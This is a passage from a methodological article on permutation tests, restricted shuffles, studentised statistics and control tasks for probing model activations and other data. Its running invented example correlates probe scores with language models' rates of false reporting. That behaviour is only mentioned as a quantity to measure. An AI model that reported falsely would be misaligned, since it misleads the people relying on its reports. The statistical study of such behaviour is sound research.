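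The bias shrinks when each fold contains more units. The bias can also distort tuning, because a heavier penalty on the weights pulls predictions closer to the training average, so leave-one-out scores make heavy penalties look worse than they are. Austin and colleagues recommend keeping the average label the same in every training set. For yes-or-no labels, this means dropping one randomly chosen training example with the opposite label to the held-out one. With this correction, logistic regression scored close to 0.5 on random data, and its median AUROC on 49 real datasets rose from 0.74 to 0.81. They also adapt the method to numerical outcomes, which a study of behaviour rates would need.

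Rerunning the full pipeline on every shuffle accounts for the bias without a correction, because the real and shuffled runs share it. Arias and colleagues, for instance, used leave-one-out error as their measure of fit and recomputed it for each shuffled set of labels. The fast method of scoring random reorderings does not account for the bias, so it would centre the null for logistic regression on 0.5, when the true centre is far lower, and would miss real but modest effects.

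The shuffled and real runs share the bias only if real and shuffled labels are spread across the folds in the same way. This mattered in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, where Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) trained decoders to tell from EEG which of several words or phrases a person was imagining. They checked each positive result by shuffling the labels within each participant and rerunning the pipeline. They used 200 shuffles for most decoders but only 50 for a neural network, because each shuffle required retraining it.

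Shuffled decoders did slightly worse than chance when trained and tested on the same person. With five phrases, chance is 20%, but the shuffled runs averaged 19.69% for a simple decoder and 19.59% for the network. Over 40 further two-way comparisons, where chance is 50%, they averaged 49.1%. When the test person was absent from the training data, the shuffled runs averaged 49.99% over another 40 comparisons.

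The difference probably arises because holding out data changes the label counts left for training. If a shuffle moves extra copies of one phrase into the test block, fewer remain for training, and the decoder learns too low a frequency for that phrase. When the test block is a whole person, shuffling within people leaves everyone's label counts unchanged, so the shuffle can't change the label proportions in the training or test data.

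Adeika and Osuagwu conclude that their within-person p-values are too small. They are right if the experimenters spread the phrases evenly over the session, because the real data would then lack the downward bias of the shuffles. If the real order was random, the real result has the same bias and the comparison is fair. Either way, the bias is too small to affect their main results. The simple decoder was right 31.5% of the time, while 95% of its shuffled runs scored below 20.6%. Adeika and Osuagwu used other tests to decide whether accuracy exceeded chance, and kept the shuffles to check whether the pipeline could produce a false signal.

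A researcher who balances the folds by label should also repeat the balancing on every shuffle, because that step uses the labels.

### Choosing the best of 32 layers

A team that trains its probes on other data can still let the test rates influence its result if it uses those rates to choose a probe. Suppose the invented team has a fixed probe for each of its model's 32 layers, correlates each probe's scores with the false-reporting rates, and reports the strongest correlation. If the layers' scores were independent of one another and of the rates, each correlation would have a 5% chance of passing the usual limit of 0.40, and the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

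The remedy is to repeat the selection procedure on every shuffle. Statisticians call this the maximum statistic, or maxT, approach, and Gröger and colleagues trace it to 1993 work by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young.

1. Compute the correlation for each of the 32 layers and record the largest, ignoring sign.
2. Shuffle the rates once and use that same new order for all 32 layers.
3. Record the largest of the 32 shuffled correlations, again ignoring sign.
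4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, count how many shuffled maxima are at least as large as the real one, and compute the p-value with the usual added 1.

If the rates are unrelated to all the layers' scores, the real maximum is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled maxima, so the test is exact. Each shuffle must apply the same order to all the layers because neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, and a shared order preserves that similarity. A separate shuffle for each layer would treat the layers as independent and make the significance threshold too high.

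The largest correction comes close to what independent layers would require. For all 32 correlations to stay below a limit c with probability 0.95, each must stay below it with probability

0.95^(1/32) = 0.9984

Each layer therefore has to pass a two-sided test at 0.16% instead of 5%. With 24 models, Pitman's approximation puts that limit at about 0.61, up from 0.40. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, also gives about 0.61 and is safe however the layers are related. At the other extreme, if all 32 layers gave identical scores, choosing among them would change nothing and the limit would stay at 0.40. Real layers fall between these extremes, and the shuffled maxima give the right limit without an estimate of how much the layers overlap.

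The team's correlation of 0.62 had a p-value of 0.0012 because the team chose one layer in advance. If 0.62 had been the best result from 32 independent layers, the p-value would have been about 0.04. If the team had also tried five token positions in each layer, and 0.62 had been the best of 160 independent combinations, the p-value would have been about 0.18. Readers therefore need to know how many alternatives the team tried to judge whether the correlation is strong evidence or hardly any.

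The maximum statistic also lets the team report every layer whose correlation exceeds the corrected limit, not only the highest, with a risk of about 5% that the list contains any layer unrelated to the rates. The measure of fit should vary by about the same amount on every layer under shuffling. Correlations with fixed scores meet this condition, since their variance is always 1/(n − 1). If the correlations come from regressions with different numbers of features, they vary by different amounts, and the regression with the most features would set the limit for all the others. The team can avoid this by first converting each layer's result to its own p-value, then recording the smallest p-value on each shuffle.

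Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shows how much a search over layers can raise the score expected by chance. Vicidomini looked for a direction in a small language model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 200 shuffles, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, reran the search over 29 layers and recorded the best held-out AUROC. These maxima averaged 0.588, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 95% fell below 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938 on 45 pairs of familiar facts, so the search can't account for that result.

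Each dataset needs its own limit. On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the best direction scored 0.638. That score would have been unremarkable on the 45 familiar pairs, but none of the 200 shuffles of the larger set reached it, because chance results vary less with more data. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, avoided the search by plotting every layer. They probed five language models for ideas people use to assign blame, such as whether someone acted on purpose, and their shuffled-label probes stayed near 50% throughout.

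The same method applies to searches over model components other than layers. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studies attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. The researchers disabled heads one at a time and found four that mattered most. All four were also among the 38 heads, out of 192, that scored highest on a measure of text copying. In 10,000 shuffles of the copying scores, this much overlap had a p-value of 0.0013. The researchers then repeated the test using the best of three measures and three cut-offs for each shuffle, to account for choices they could have made. The p-value rose tenfold, to 0.0133. The overlap still looks unlikely to be due to chance, but a result with an initial p-value of 0.01 would probably not have remained significant after the same adjustment.

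### Giving the shuffled probes a fair chance

A shuffled probe can also do badly for reasons other than the lack of signal, which makes the real probe look better than it is. Tuning the penalty on the real rates and reusing it for every shuffle can cause this. A light penalty often works best when the signal is strong, but it lets a probe trained on noise overfit. Rerunning the tuning on each shuffle removes this handicap, though others are harder to spot.

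*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether a language model that explains its answer draws on whatever led it to that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then estimated a direction in the activations for each pair of options the expert might name, edited the activations along it, and measured how far the start of the model's explanation shifted.

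For comparison, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the option labels in the training questions only, then estimated new directions by the same procedure and made the same edits on the same test questions. The concern was that shuffling might break the estimation itself, because the method can compare option A with option C only if the training questions link them, either directly or through a chain such as A with B and B with C. Without a link, a direction estimated from shuffled labels would be useless for reasons unrelated to the expert's sentence.

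Eftekharizadeh generated 200 scrambles for each fold and checked whether each one connected all the options. Every scramble did, while the real data sometimes split into two or three unconnected groups, so the scrambled directions were, if anything, easier to estimate. But the scrambled questions contained a wider variety of option pairs than the real ones, which Eftekharizadeh reports as a difference the check could not remove.

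The check matters because, in the model with the largest effect, the scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the shift that the real direction caused, with edits of similar size. The real direction had clearly beaten random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations, so anyone using only that comparison would have credited the whole shift to the expert's sentence. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but its real and scrambled edits differed in size, so the larger shift may partly reflect how much each edit changed the activations.

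## When labels cannot be shuffled freely

The p-value of 0.0012 for the invented probe is correct only if the false-reporting rates are exchangeable across the 24 models. The way the team made its models can violate that condition. Suppose the team trained four variants of its language model and then fine-tuned each on six datasets, giving four families of six models. Models in the same family start from the same weights, so they tend to have similar probe scores and similar rates, even if scores and rates are otherwise unrelated.

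A free shuffle scatters each family's rates across all four families, so related models no longer have similar rates. The shuffled rates then act as 24 independent data points, although the real ones act more like four. Large correlations often arise by chance when there are only a few independent data points, so the free shuffle underestimates how common they are.

### How much too narrow the null is

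We can estimate the error from how closely family members resemble each other. Let ρₛ be the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family, let ρᵧ be the same correlation for their rates, and let m be the number of models in each family. After rescaling scores and rates to have mean 0 and variance 1, r is roughly the average of the n products sᵢyᵢ. If scores and rates are unrelated, the variance of the sum of these products is the sum, over every pair of units i and j, of the average of sᵢsⱼ times the average of yᵢyⱼ. Each unit contributes 1 when paired with itself, ρₛρᵧ when paired with each of its m − 1 relatives, and 0 when paired with anything else. The variance is therefore larger than it would be for independent units by a factor of about

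1 + (m − 1)ρₛρᵧ

If both correlations are 0.8, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.64 = 4.2. The standard deviation of chance correlations is then √4.2, or about two, times what the free shuffle gives, so it rises from 0.21 to 0.43. This puts the team's 0.62 about one and a half standard deviations from zero instead of three, giving a p-value of roughly 0.15. If scores and rates are roughly bell-shaped, an unrelated probe would appear significant under a free shuffle more than a third of the time on families like these.

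The formula is only approximate, and four families are too few to estimate ρₛ and ρᵧ well, but it helps identify when a free shuffle could mislead. If family members resemble each other in their rates but not in their scores, the product is zero and the free shuffle is fine. Large groups can make the free shuffle unreliable even when the resemblance is weak. For example, a team might write 50 prompts from each of 20 templates. If both within-template correlations are 0.3, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.09 = 5.4, and the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 185 independent ones.

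Textbook tests that ignore groups fail in the same way. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) simulated grouped data from two populations with equal means. In the worst settings, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives 9% to 14% of the time. Shuffles that accounted for the groups brought the rate close to 5%.

### Shuffling within families

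A restricted shuffle preserves known dependence by moving labels only within groups, or by moving whole groups. Each restriction changes the null hypothesis. Restricted shuffles are well established in other fields. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) lists several uses, including genetic studies that shuffle traits only locally because the population contains distinct subgroups.

| Shuffle | Null hypothesis | Arrangements of 24 units |
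|---|---|---|
| Free | Scores and rates are unrelated, and all units are exchangeable | 6 × 10²³ |
| Within families | Scores and rates are unrelated among models of the same family | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Whole families | A family's scores are unrelated to its rates | 24 |
| Circular shift, for 24 checkpoints of one run | Two stationary series are unrelated at their real alignment | 24 |

Shuffling within families tests whether the probe predicts anything beyond family membership. To see what it does to the team's result, we can split the correlation into two parts. Suppose differences between families account for 80% of the variance in the scores and 80% of the variance in the rates. Then

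r = 0.8 × r_between + 0.2 × r_within

where r_between is the correlation between the four families' average scores and average rates, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each family's averages. If r_between is 0.70 and r_within is 0.30, the total is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Almost all of the team's correlation comes from differences between families.

A within-family shuffle does not change the 0.56, so the shuffled correlations cluster around it, with a standard deviation of only 0.045. Counting results "at least as far from zero" no longer makes sense for a two-sided test, because even unusually low shuffled correlations are far above zero. The team should instead subtract the family averages and test r_within. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) supports this step for regression by proving that shuffling residuals (what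 a regression leaves unexplained) within groups is valid in large samples, even with only a few groups, if the predictor is centred in each group.

For the invented models, the within-family p-value is about 0.19, so the team can't claim that its probe predicts false reporting beyond what model family predicts. It can't rule this out either, because subtracting the family averages removes most of the variation, and the test would miss a true within-family correlation of 0.30 about three times in four.

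Linguists face the same difficulty because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether a language's type of affix (such as a prefix or suffix) correlates with its type of adposition (such as a preposition or postposition). It fits a model with separate correlations across and within language families instead of shuffling labels. The correlation across families is clearly positive, with 95% probability of lying between 0.49 and 0.86. The estimate within families is 0.50, but its interval runs from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data barely constrain it.

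Prompts from shared templates need a similar design, for which Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, provide a machine learning precedent. They check whether a program for statistical inference is accurate by training a classifier to distinguish its output from samples of the correct distribution. Each simulated dataset produces a batch of examples that share its data. They keep each batch entirely in the training or validation set, then shuffle labels only within validation batches to get a p-value.

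Sometimes units are grouped in two ways at once, such as by model and by template. If each combination has several prompts, the researcher can shuffle labels within each combination. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) shows that this kind of shuffle is valid in small samples, however much the combinations differ, provided that the prompts within each combination are exchangeable.

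Researchers should define the groups without using the labels they plan to shuffle. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) makes this a condition of its exactness guarantee. They may group models by training history, or even by activations, but the guarantee no longer holds if they draw the groups after seeing which models report falsely.

### Moving whole families

Shuffling whole families moves all six of one family's rates to another family as a block. Members of the same family still have similar rates, so the null distribution is about as wide as it should be. Unlike within-family shuffling, this test uses the differences between families, but its effective sample size is four, the number of families.

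Four blocks can be ordered in only 24 ways, the same as four single models, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042. If four of the 24 orders, including the real one, give a correlation of at least 0.62, the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17.

Blocks must also be the same size to swap labels. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018), which covers experiments on grouped subjects, recommends shuffling treatments within groups when members of a group received different treatments. When a whole group received the same treatment, only groups of equal size can swap treatments, which the paper warns may leave few arrangements. If the team's families had 7, 6, 6 and 5 models, only the two families of six could swap labels, and the p-value could not be lower than 0.5.

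A compromise is to split each rate into a family effect and the model's deviation from it. *A Permutation Test on Complex Sample Data* (2017) describes a test that shuffles the group effects among groups, then the deviations within each group. The invented models allow about 6 × 10¹² such arrangements, so the p-value can fall well below 0.042, but only if the probe also ranks models well within their families. The method's large-sample guarantee requires many units in every group, and each family here has only six models.

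It is better to plan for more families. Eight families of three also make 24 models, but the families can be ordered in 40,320 ways. If both within-family correlations were still 0.8, the variance factor would fall from 4.2 to 2.3. Adding a seventh or eighth model to each of the four existing families would help much less.

### A classifier that recognises people

Similarity within groups causes a second problem when members of the same group appear in both the training and test data. A probe can learn to identify the group and predict its typical label without learning anything about the behaviour. Medical researchers call this identity confounding when each group is one patient's data.

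Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, tested for it in phone recordings from a study of Parkinson's disease. They used recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age and education, who had each supplied at least 100. When they split the recordings at random into training and test sets, a classifier based on voice features scored an AUROC of 0.952.

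The researchers then shuffled the diagnoses by person, so that all of a man's recordings received the same new label, and retrained the classifier each time. This breaks any link between voice and disease but still lets the classifier recognise individual men. The median score over 10,000 shuffles was 0.954, slightly higher than the 0.952 it scored with the real diagnoses, and the p-value was 0.58. If the researchers had shuffled recordings individually, the shuffled scores would have centred on 0.5, and 0.952 would have looked like very strong evidence that the classifier could detect the disease.

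When no man appeared in both the training and test sets, there was still no evidence that the voice classifier could detect disease (p = 0.72). A classifier based on how the men tapped their screens also relied heavily on identity but did better, with a p-value of 0.014 when recordings were divided at random and 0.055 when the men were kept separate. The second result is weaker evidence, though the classifier had only 11 men to train on. In larger groups of up to 290 people, the p-values for tapping tended to fall.

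Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated recordings from 20 people in which disease had no effect, and found that almost any stable difference between people inflated the classifier's score. When successive recordings from the same person were similar, the classifier scored 0.80, and the median score with shuffled labels was 0.77. When people differed only in their average measurements, it scored 0.89, with a p-value of 0.47.

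The same could happen to a probe whose training and test prompts come from the same templates. If every prompt in a template has the same label, shuffling labels by template and retraining would expose the problem, and keeping each template in only one set would prevent it. But the shuffle accounts only for dependence the researcher knows about. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched the men by age because a shuffle by person would not have revealed a classifier detecting age.

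### Checkpoints in order

Checkpoints from a single training run are related in a different way. Each has most of its training in common with its neighbours, so scores and rates usually change gradually. Suppose the correlation between a score and the next one is 0.9, the correlation fades by the same factor with every further step, and the same is true of the rates. For a long series, the variance factor is then

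(1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 9.5

and the correct null is about three times as wide as the one from a free shuffle.

A circular shift preserves this gradual change. The researcher slides the series of rates along by a random number of checkpoints and moves the rates that run past the end to the start. This is reasonable if the series is stationary, meaning that its average, its variability and the similarity between neighbouring rates stay the same over time. With 24 checkpoints there are only 24 positions, counting the real one, and a shift of one or two steps barely changes the correlation.

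The test can fail completely when training isn't stationary, as is often the case. Suppose the probe score and the behaviour rate both rise steadily during training for unrelated reasons. No shift can match the real alignment, because every shift puts some high rates next to low scores. The one-sided p-value is therefore always 1/24, or 0.042, and the test classifies any two rising series as related. Removing the trend doesn't always help, because the step-to-step changes in an exponential curve form another exponential curve, as Yuan and Shou (2025) point out in *Permute-match tests detect significant correlations between time series despite nonstationarity*.

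A comparison on brain recordings shows how much the choice of method affects the null distribution. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) used EEG from 121 people who listened to the same 15-minute story. For each of eight features of the speech, such as its loudness over time, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the feature from the EEG. They correlated the reconstruction with the real feature in short windows. Five-second windows gave 175 correlations per person.

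Geirnaert and colleagues compared four ways of breaking the link between the loudness curve and its reconstruction in those five-second windows:

- Random shuffling, which reorders the individual time points, gave by far the narrowest null. Real loudness changes smoothly and a shuffled version jumps about, so it almost never matches a smooth reconstruction by chance.
- Circular shifting gave a broad null with a mean above zero and a second bump at high correlations, because small shifts left the two signals partly aligned. Obtaining 100 sufficiently different shifts would take a window of at least 4.25 minutes.
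- Phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of each frequency in the signal but randomises its timing, also gave a broad null. It destroys features of real speech such as abrupt onsets.
- Misalignment, which pairs the reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story, gave a null with a single peak.

Geirnaert and colleagues prefer misalignment because it tests whether the brain follows a given stretch of speech more closely than other real speech. They had no known correct null to compare the methods against, so their preference rests on argument. By far the strongest part of that argument is the case against free shuffling, which produces a signal too jagged to stand in for anything the listeners could have heard. Misalignment still requires the speech to have similar statistics throughout the recording, and the substitute passage must be far enough from the original to be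 unrelated to it.

The comparison also shows why a raw correlation is hard to interpret. When the researchers kept only the part of the loudness curve between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, the average correlation was among the highest of the eight features, even though such a narrow band carries little information about speech. The filtered curve is nearly a regular wave, and two regular waves often line up by chance. When the researchers compared this feature with its own null, it had far fewer significant windows than other features.

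For probes, the closest equivalent to misalignment is pairing one training run's scores with another run's rates. Yuan and Shou describe a test of this kind for repeated experiments. The researcher calculates the correlation within each run, averages the results, and compares this average with the averages after swapping whole rate series between runs. A trend common to all the runs can't produce a false positive, because it is still present after the swaps. The test is valid if either the score series or the rate series are exchangeable across runs.

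With n runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/n!, which is 0.17 for three runs and 0.042 for four. Yuan and Shou developed a test that can give a smaller p-value when the evidence is very strong. It checks whether every run's scores correlate better with its own rates than with the rates of any other run. If scores and rates are unrelated, this happens with probability at most 1/nⁿ, or 0.037 for three runs and 0.004 for four. The test requires a slightly stronger assumption, that the runs are independent draws from the same source. Yuan and Shou used it on recordings of three groups of zebrafish and confirmed that the fish swim faster when they face the same way.

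All these tests assume that the two complete series are unrelated under the null hypothesis, which can be too strong if earlier outputs affect later inputs, as when an automated attacker chooses each prompt after reading the model's last reply. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, address this problem for experiments where a subject's choices influence the next stimulus. They redraw only what the experimenter randomised, and only in ways consistent with everything else on record. In one simulation, a player couldn't see a signal but timed button presses strategically, and the method wrongly concluded that the player could see it in 45 of 1,000 experiments, close to the intended 5%. It detected a player who could see the signal in 997. The method requires a random choice with known probabilities, so it can't be used in a study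 that only observes scores and rates.

### Unequal noise in the rates

Even with unrelated models from 24 separate sources, the shuffle test can reject a true correlation of zero too often if the spread of the rates depends on the score, as DiCiccio and Romano showed. Unequal sampling can easily cause this.

Suppose every model has the same long-run rate of false reporting, so the measured rates differ only through sampling noise. The team samples 50 outputs from most models but only 10 from the most expensive third, so the measured rates for that third have five times the variance. If the expensive models have very high or very low probe scores, and the rest have scores near the average, then τ² is about 2.1. In a large study of this kind, a nominal 5% test would reject about 18% of the time. If the models with middling scores had the noisy rates instead, τ² would be 0.27, and the test would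 almost never reject and would miss many real associations. Sampling the same number of outputs from every model removes this cause of unequal variance.

When the noise is unavoidable, the team can studentise the correlation, which means dividing it by its estimated τ. DiCiccio and Romano tested this in simulations. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated datasets in which a 5% test wrongly rejected zero correlation.

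| Simulated data | Ordinary, n = 25 | Studentised, n = 25 | Ordinary, n = 200 | Studentised, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and bell-shaped | 4.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Dependent, with frequent extreme values | 9.8% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 5.7% |
| Dependent, with even more extreme values | 19.2% | 10.2% | 29.0% | 7.0% |

More data made the ordinary test worse on the dependent datasets. Studentising helped a lot at both sample sizes, but with 25 units and very extreme values the error rate was still twice the nominal rate.

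Using ranks also reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, Yu and Hutson (2020) ran one-sided tests on data in which half the points followed a rising line and half a falling one, so the overall correlation was zero. The ordinary shuffle test of Spearman's correlation rejected the null hypothesis 9% to 10% of the time at every sample size from 10 to 200. Studentising the statistic lowered the rate to between 4.9% and 5.7%.

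Studentising the statistic can change the conclusion on real data. DiCiccio and Romano tested whether the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms were correlated. The ordinary shuffle gave a p-value of 0.039 and the studentised one 0.167. On a sample of 30 people from a heart disease study, studentising lowered the p-value for the correlation between blood pressure and obesity from 0.091 to 0.009. The correlation in the full dataset of 462 people is 0.23, so rejecting the hypothesis of zero correlation was probably correct.

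Studentising does not help when models belong to the same family or are checkpoints of the same model, because DiCiccio and Romano's proof assumes independent units. DiCiccio and Romano do cover models that differ in a measured quantity, such as size, that may affect both score and rate. In a procedure that David Freedman and David Lane proposed in 1983, the researcher predicts each rate from model size alone, shuffles the prediction errors among the models, and adds them back to the predictions. This preserves the relation between size and rate in each shuffled dataset. The researcher then regresses rate on size and probe score in the real data and in each shuffled dataset, and compares the score's contribution. The procedure is only approximate, and if the noise depends on the score or on size, it is valid in large samples only when the measure of that contribution is studentised.

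## Control tasks built from random labels

The voice classifier in the Parkinson's study seemed to detect a disease when it was mostly recognising individual men. A probe can take a similar shortcut by memorising which label goes with which word. The term "control task" comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which introduced a test of whether a probe that accurately labels parts of speech has done this or reads them from the model's activations.

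A word's activations usually reveal which word it is, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe could therefore learn a small dictionary during training and score well even if the model didn't represent parts of speech. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, gives a toy example in which a language has three parts of speech but the model's representation separates only two groups of words. If the activations also reveal each word's identity, the probe can memorise which words belong to the third part of speech, and the model will wrongly appear to distinguish all three.

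### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang's probes used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word in a collection of English text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, using the same tag frequencies as the real data. If they assigned "dog" the tag for a past-tense verb, every "dog" in the training and test text had that tag, whatever the sentence.

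These tags are random, so ELMo can't have learned them from its training text. But each word keeps the same tag in every context, so a probe can still predict tags correctly on held-out text if it has memorised the tag for each word. On words missing from the probe's own training data, it can do no better than chance. If 95% of the test words appeared in that data and chance accuracy is 10%, the highest expected accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 95.5%.

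Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained each kind of probe once on the real tags and once on the random ones. The table shows the results for the first of ELMo's two main layers. A hidden layer is an extra stage of computation that lets a probe combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
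|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe was much better at memorising, so its advantage on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo encodes anything the linear probe missed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't help here, as 40% dropout slightly raised the large probe's accuracy on random tags, to 93.4%.

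Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, the same order that several earlier studies had found. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second, because the probe learned random tags less well from the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there, which could account for its extra 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. According to the blog post, the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of whether the first layer represents parts of speech better.

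Accuracy alone can also mislead when comparing trained and untrained versions of ELMo. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on a version whose main layers had never been trained and 97.0% on the trained second layer, which would suggest that training added nothing. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained version and 8.8 on the trained layer, so the two scores probably had different sources.

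### Two different tests with one name

If Hewitt and Liang had instead shuffled the tags among all the word occurrences, "dog" could have been a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next. Recognising the word would then not help a probe predict its tag in a new sentence. A large probe could still memorise the training examples, but on held-out text it could do no better than guess the most common tag every time. Subtracting the accuracy on shuffled tags would therefore correct only for guessing, and a probe that had memorised each word's usual tag would pass easily.

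Researchers now use "control task" for both tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but doesn't mention that each type of input must keep the same label. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict, from the representations of two country names, whether the countries share a border. For their control task, they randomly permuted the answers. The probes scored 81% to 87% on the real answers and 49% to 52% on the permuted ones, so their selectivity is roughly their accuracy on the real answers minus 50 percentage points. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer and treats above-chance accuracy on these answers as a sign of probe capacity. But memorising the training questions doesn't help a probe on held-out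 ones, so even a very flexible probe should score near chance. Yu and colleagues permute only the training labels and use the clearer name "shuffled-label control".

Both kinds of random label can reveal a probe that has only learned which answers are common. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested probes that predict an object's colour from the activations of six language models, counting a prediction as correct if the right answer was in the probe's top ten. In one model, accuracy was 82% with the real labels and 88% with the control labels. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well by ranking them all in its top ten for every object. The control probe matched or beat the real one in all six models, and the paper reports no evidence that colour was decodable in any of them.

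Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran both kinds of control on the same data. They took the activations at each token of a model's written reasoning, inserted them into another run where the model had to answer the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict from a token's activations whether the insertion would work. Insertions from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a token's position.

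The first control gives every token at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels only among tokens at the same position (a restricted shuffle). The table shows the average AUROC on held-out questions from 25 sets.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
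| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores on random labels show that the probes can partly recognise positions and recall arbitrary labels for them. The scores on shuffled labels show how much position helps when each position keeps its real success rate. For Llama, position alone therefore scores about 0.05 above guessing, and the real probe scores 0.336 above it. The averages hide a failure on questions about causal judgement, where Qwen's probe scored only 0.524, 0.021 below its score on the random position labels.

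### Random rates for families and templates

For behaviour rates, the equivalent of a word is a group of related units, such as a model family or a prompt template. Suppose the invented team had only its own 24 models and split them into training and test sets, each with members of all four families. A probe could learn to recognise each family and predict its average rate of false reporting. The team can check for this as follows.

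1. Draw a random rate for each family and give it to all six members.
2. Train a new probe on five members of each family, with the same settings as the real probe.
3. Predict the random rates of the four held-out models, then repeat the training until every model has been held out once.
4. Correlate the predictions with the random rates.
5. Repeat everything with new random rates and average the correlations.

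If the average correlation is high, the probe can recognise families, and its correlation with the real rates may come from the same ability. A linear probe can easily learn to recognise families. With three or more independent features, it can fit any four values to the four families' average activations, and the fit extends to held-out members if the families are far enough apart that each member falls near the rest of its family.

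The random rates in step 1 are easier to predict than the real ones because they don't vary within a family. A probe that perfectly identifies each model's family, and nothing more, would have a correlation of 1 with the random rates but at most √0.8, or about 0.89, with the real ones, because only 80% of their variance lies between families. Selectivity would be no higher than −0.11, but only because the control was easier. To correct this, the team can give the random family rates the same spread as the real family averages, then add each model's real deviation from its family's average, shuffled within the family. Hewitt and Liang matched the frequencies of their random tags to those of the real ones for a similar reason.

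Step 5 matters more here than it did for ELMo. A vocabulary contains thousands of words, so chance effects average out within a single draw. With only four families, the correlation between the random rates and the real family averages has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, so a single draw could easily resemble the real rates or their reverse.

The Parkinson's researchers had in effect already run this control when they shuffled diagnoses by person and retrained their classifier. The classifier did about as well with shuffled diagnoses as with real ones, so its selectivity was close to zero. Because they repeated the shuffle many times, they could also report a p-value. Selectivity from a single random draw is a difference between two scores, and Hewitt and Liang set no threshold for how large it should be.

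The team's actual probe was trained on other models, without any of these 24 rates. If those models came from different families, the probe could not have learned the averages for these four families, and random rates for the 24 models would give a correlation near zero however flexible the probe was. If some of the training models belonged to the same four families, the team should assign them the random rates too and retrain the probe. The random-label control is most useful when the team can't keep whole families out of training, or for checking how much an earlier result depended on recognising families.

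### What low selectivity can mean

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the labels, but doesn't show that it did. A probe with 1,000 hidden units might decode part-of-speech information that is present in ELMo's representations and still have low selectivity, because it could also learn a random label for each word if trained to. Selectivity therefore arguably reflects the probe's capacity as much as the representation.

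Hewitt and Liang argue that the more a probe can memorise, the weaker its accuracy is as evidence about the model. One way to check whether memorisation explains a particular result is to shrink the probe, as they did. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 12.2 points on the random tags but only 0.1 on the real ones, so the result for real tags didn't depend on the extra capacity.

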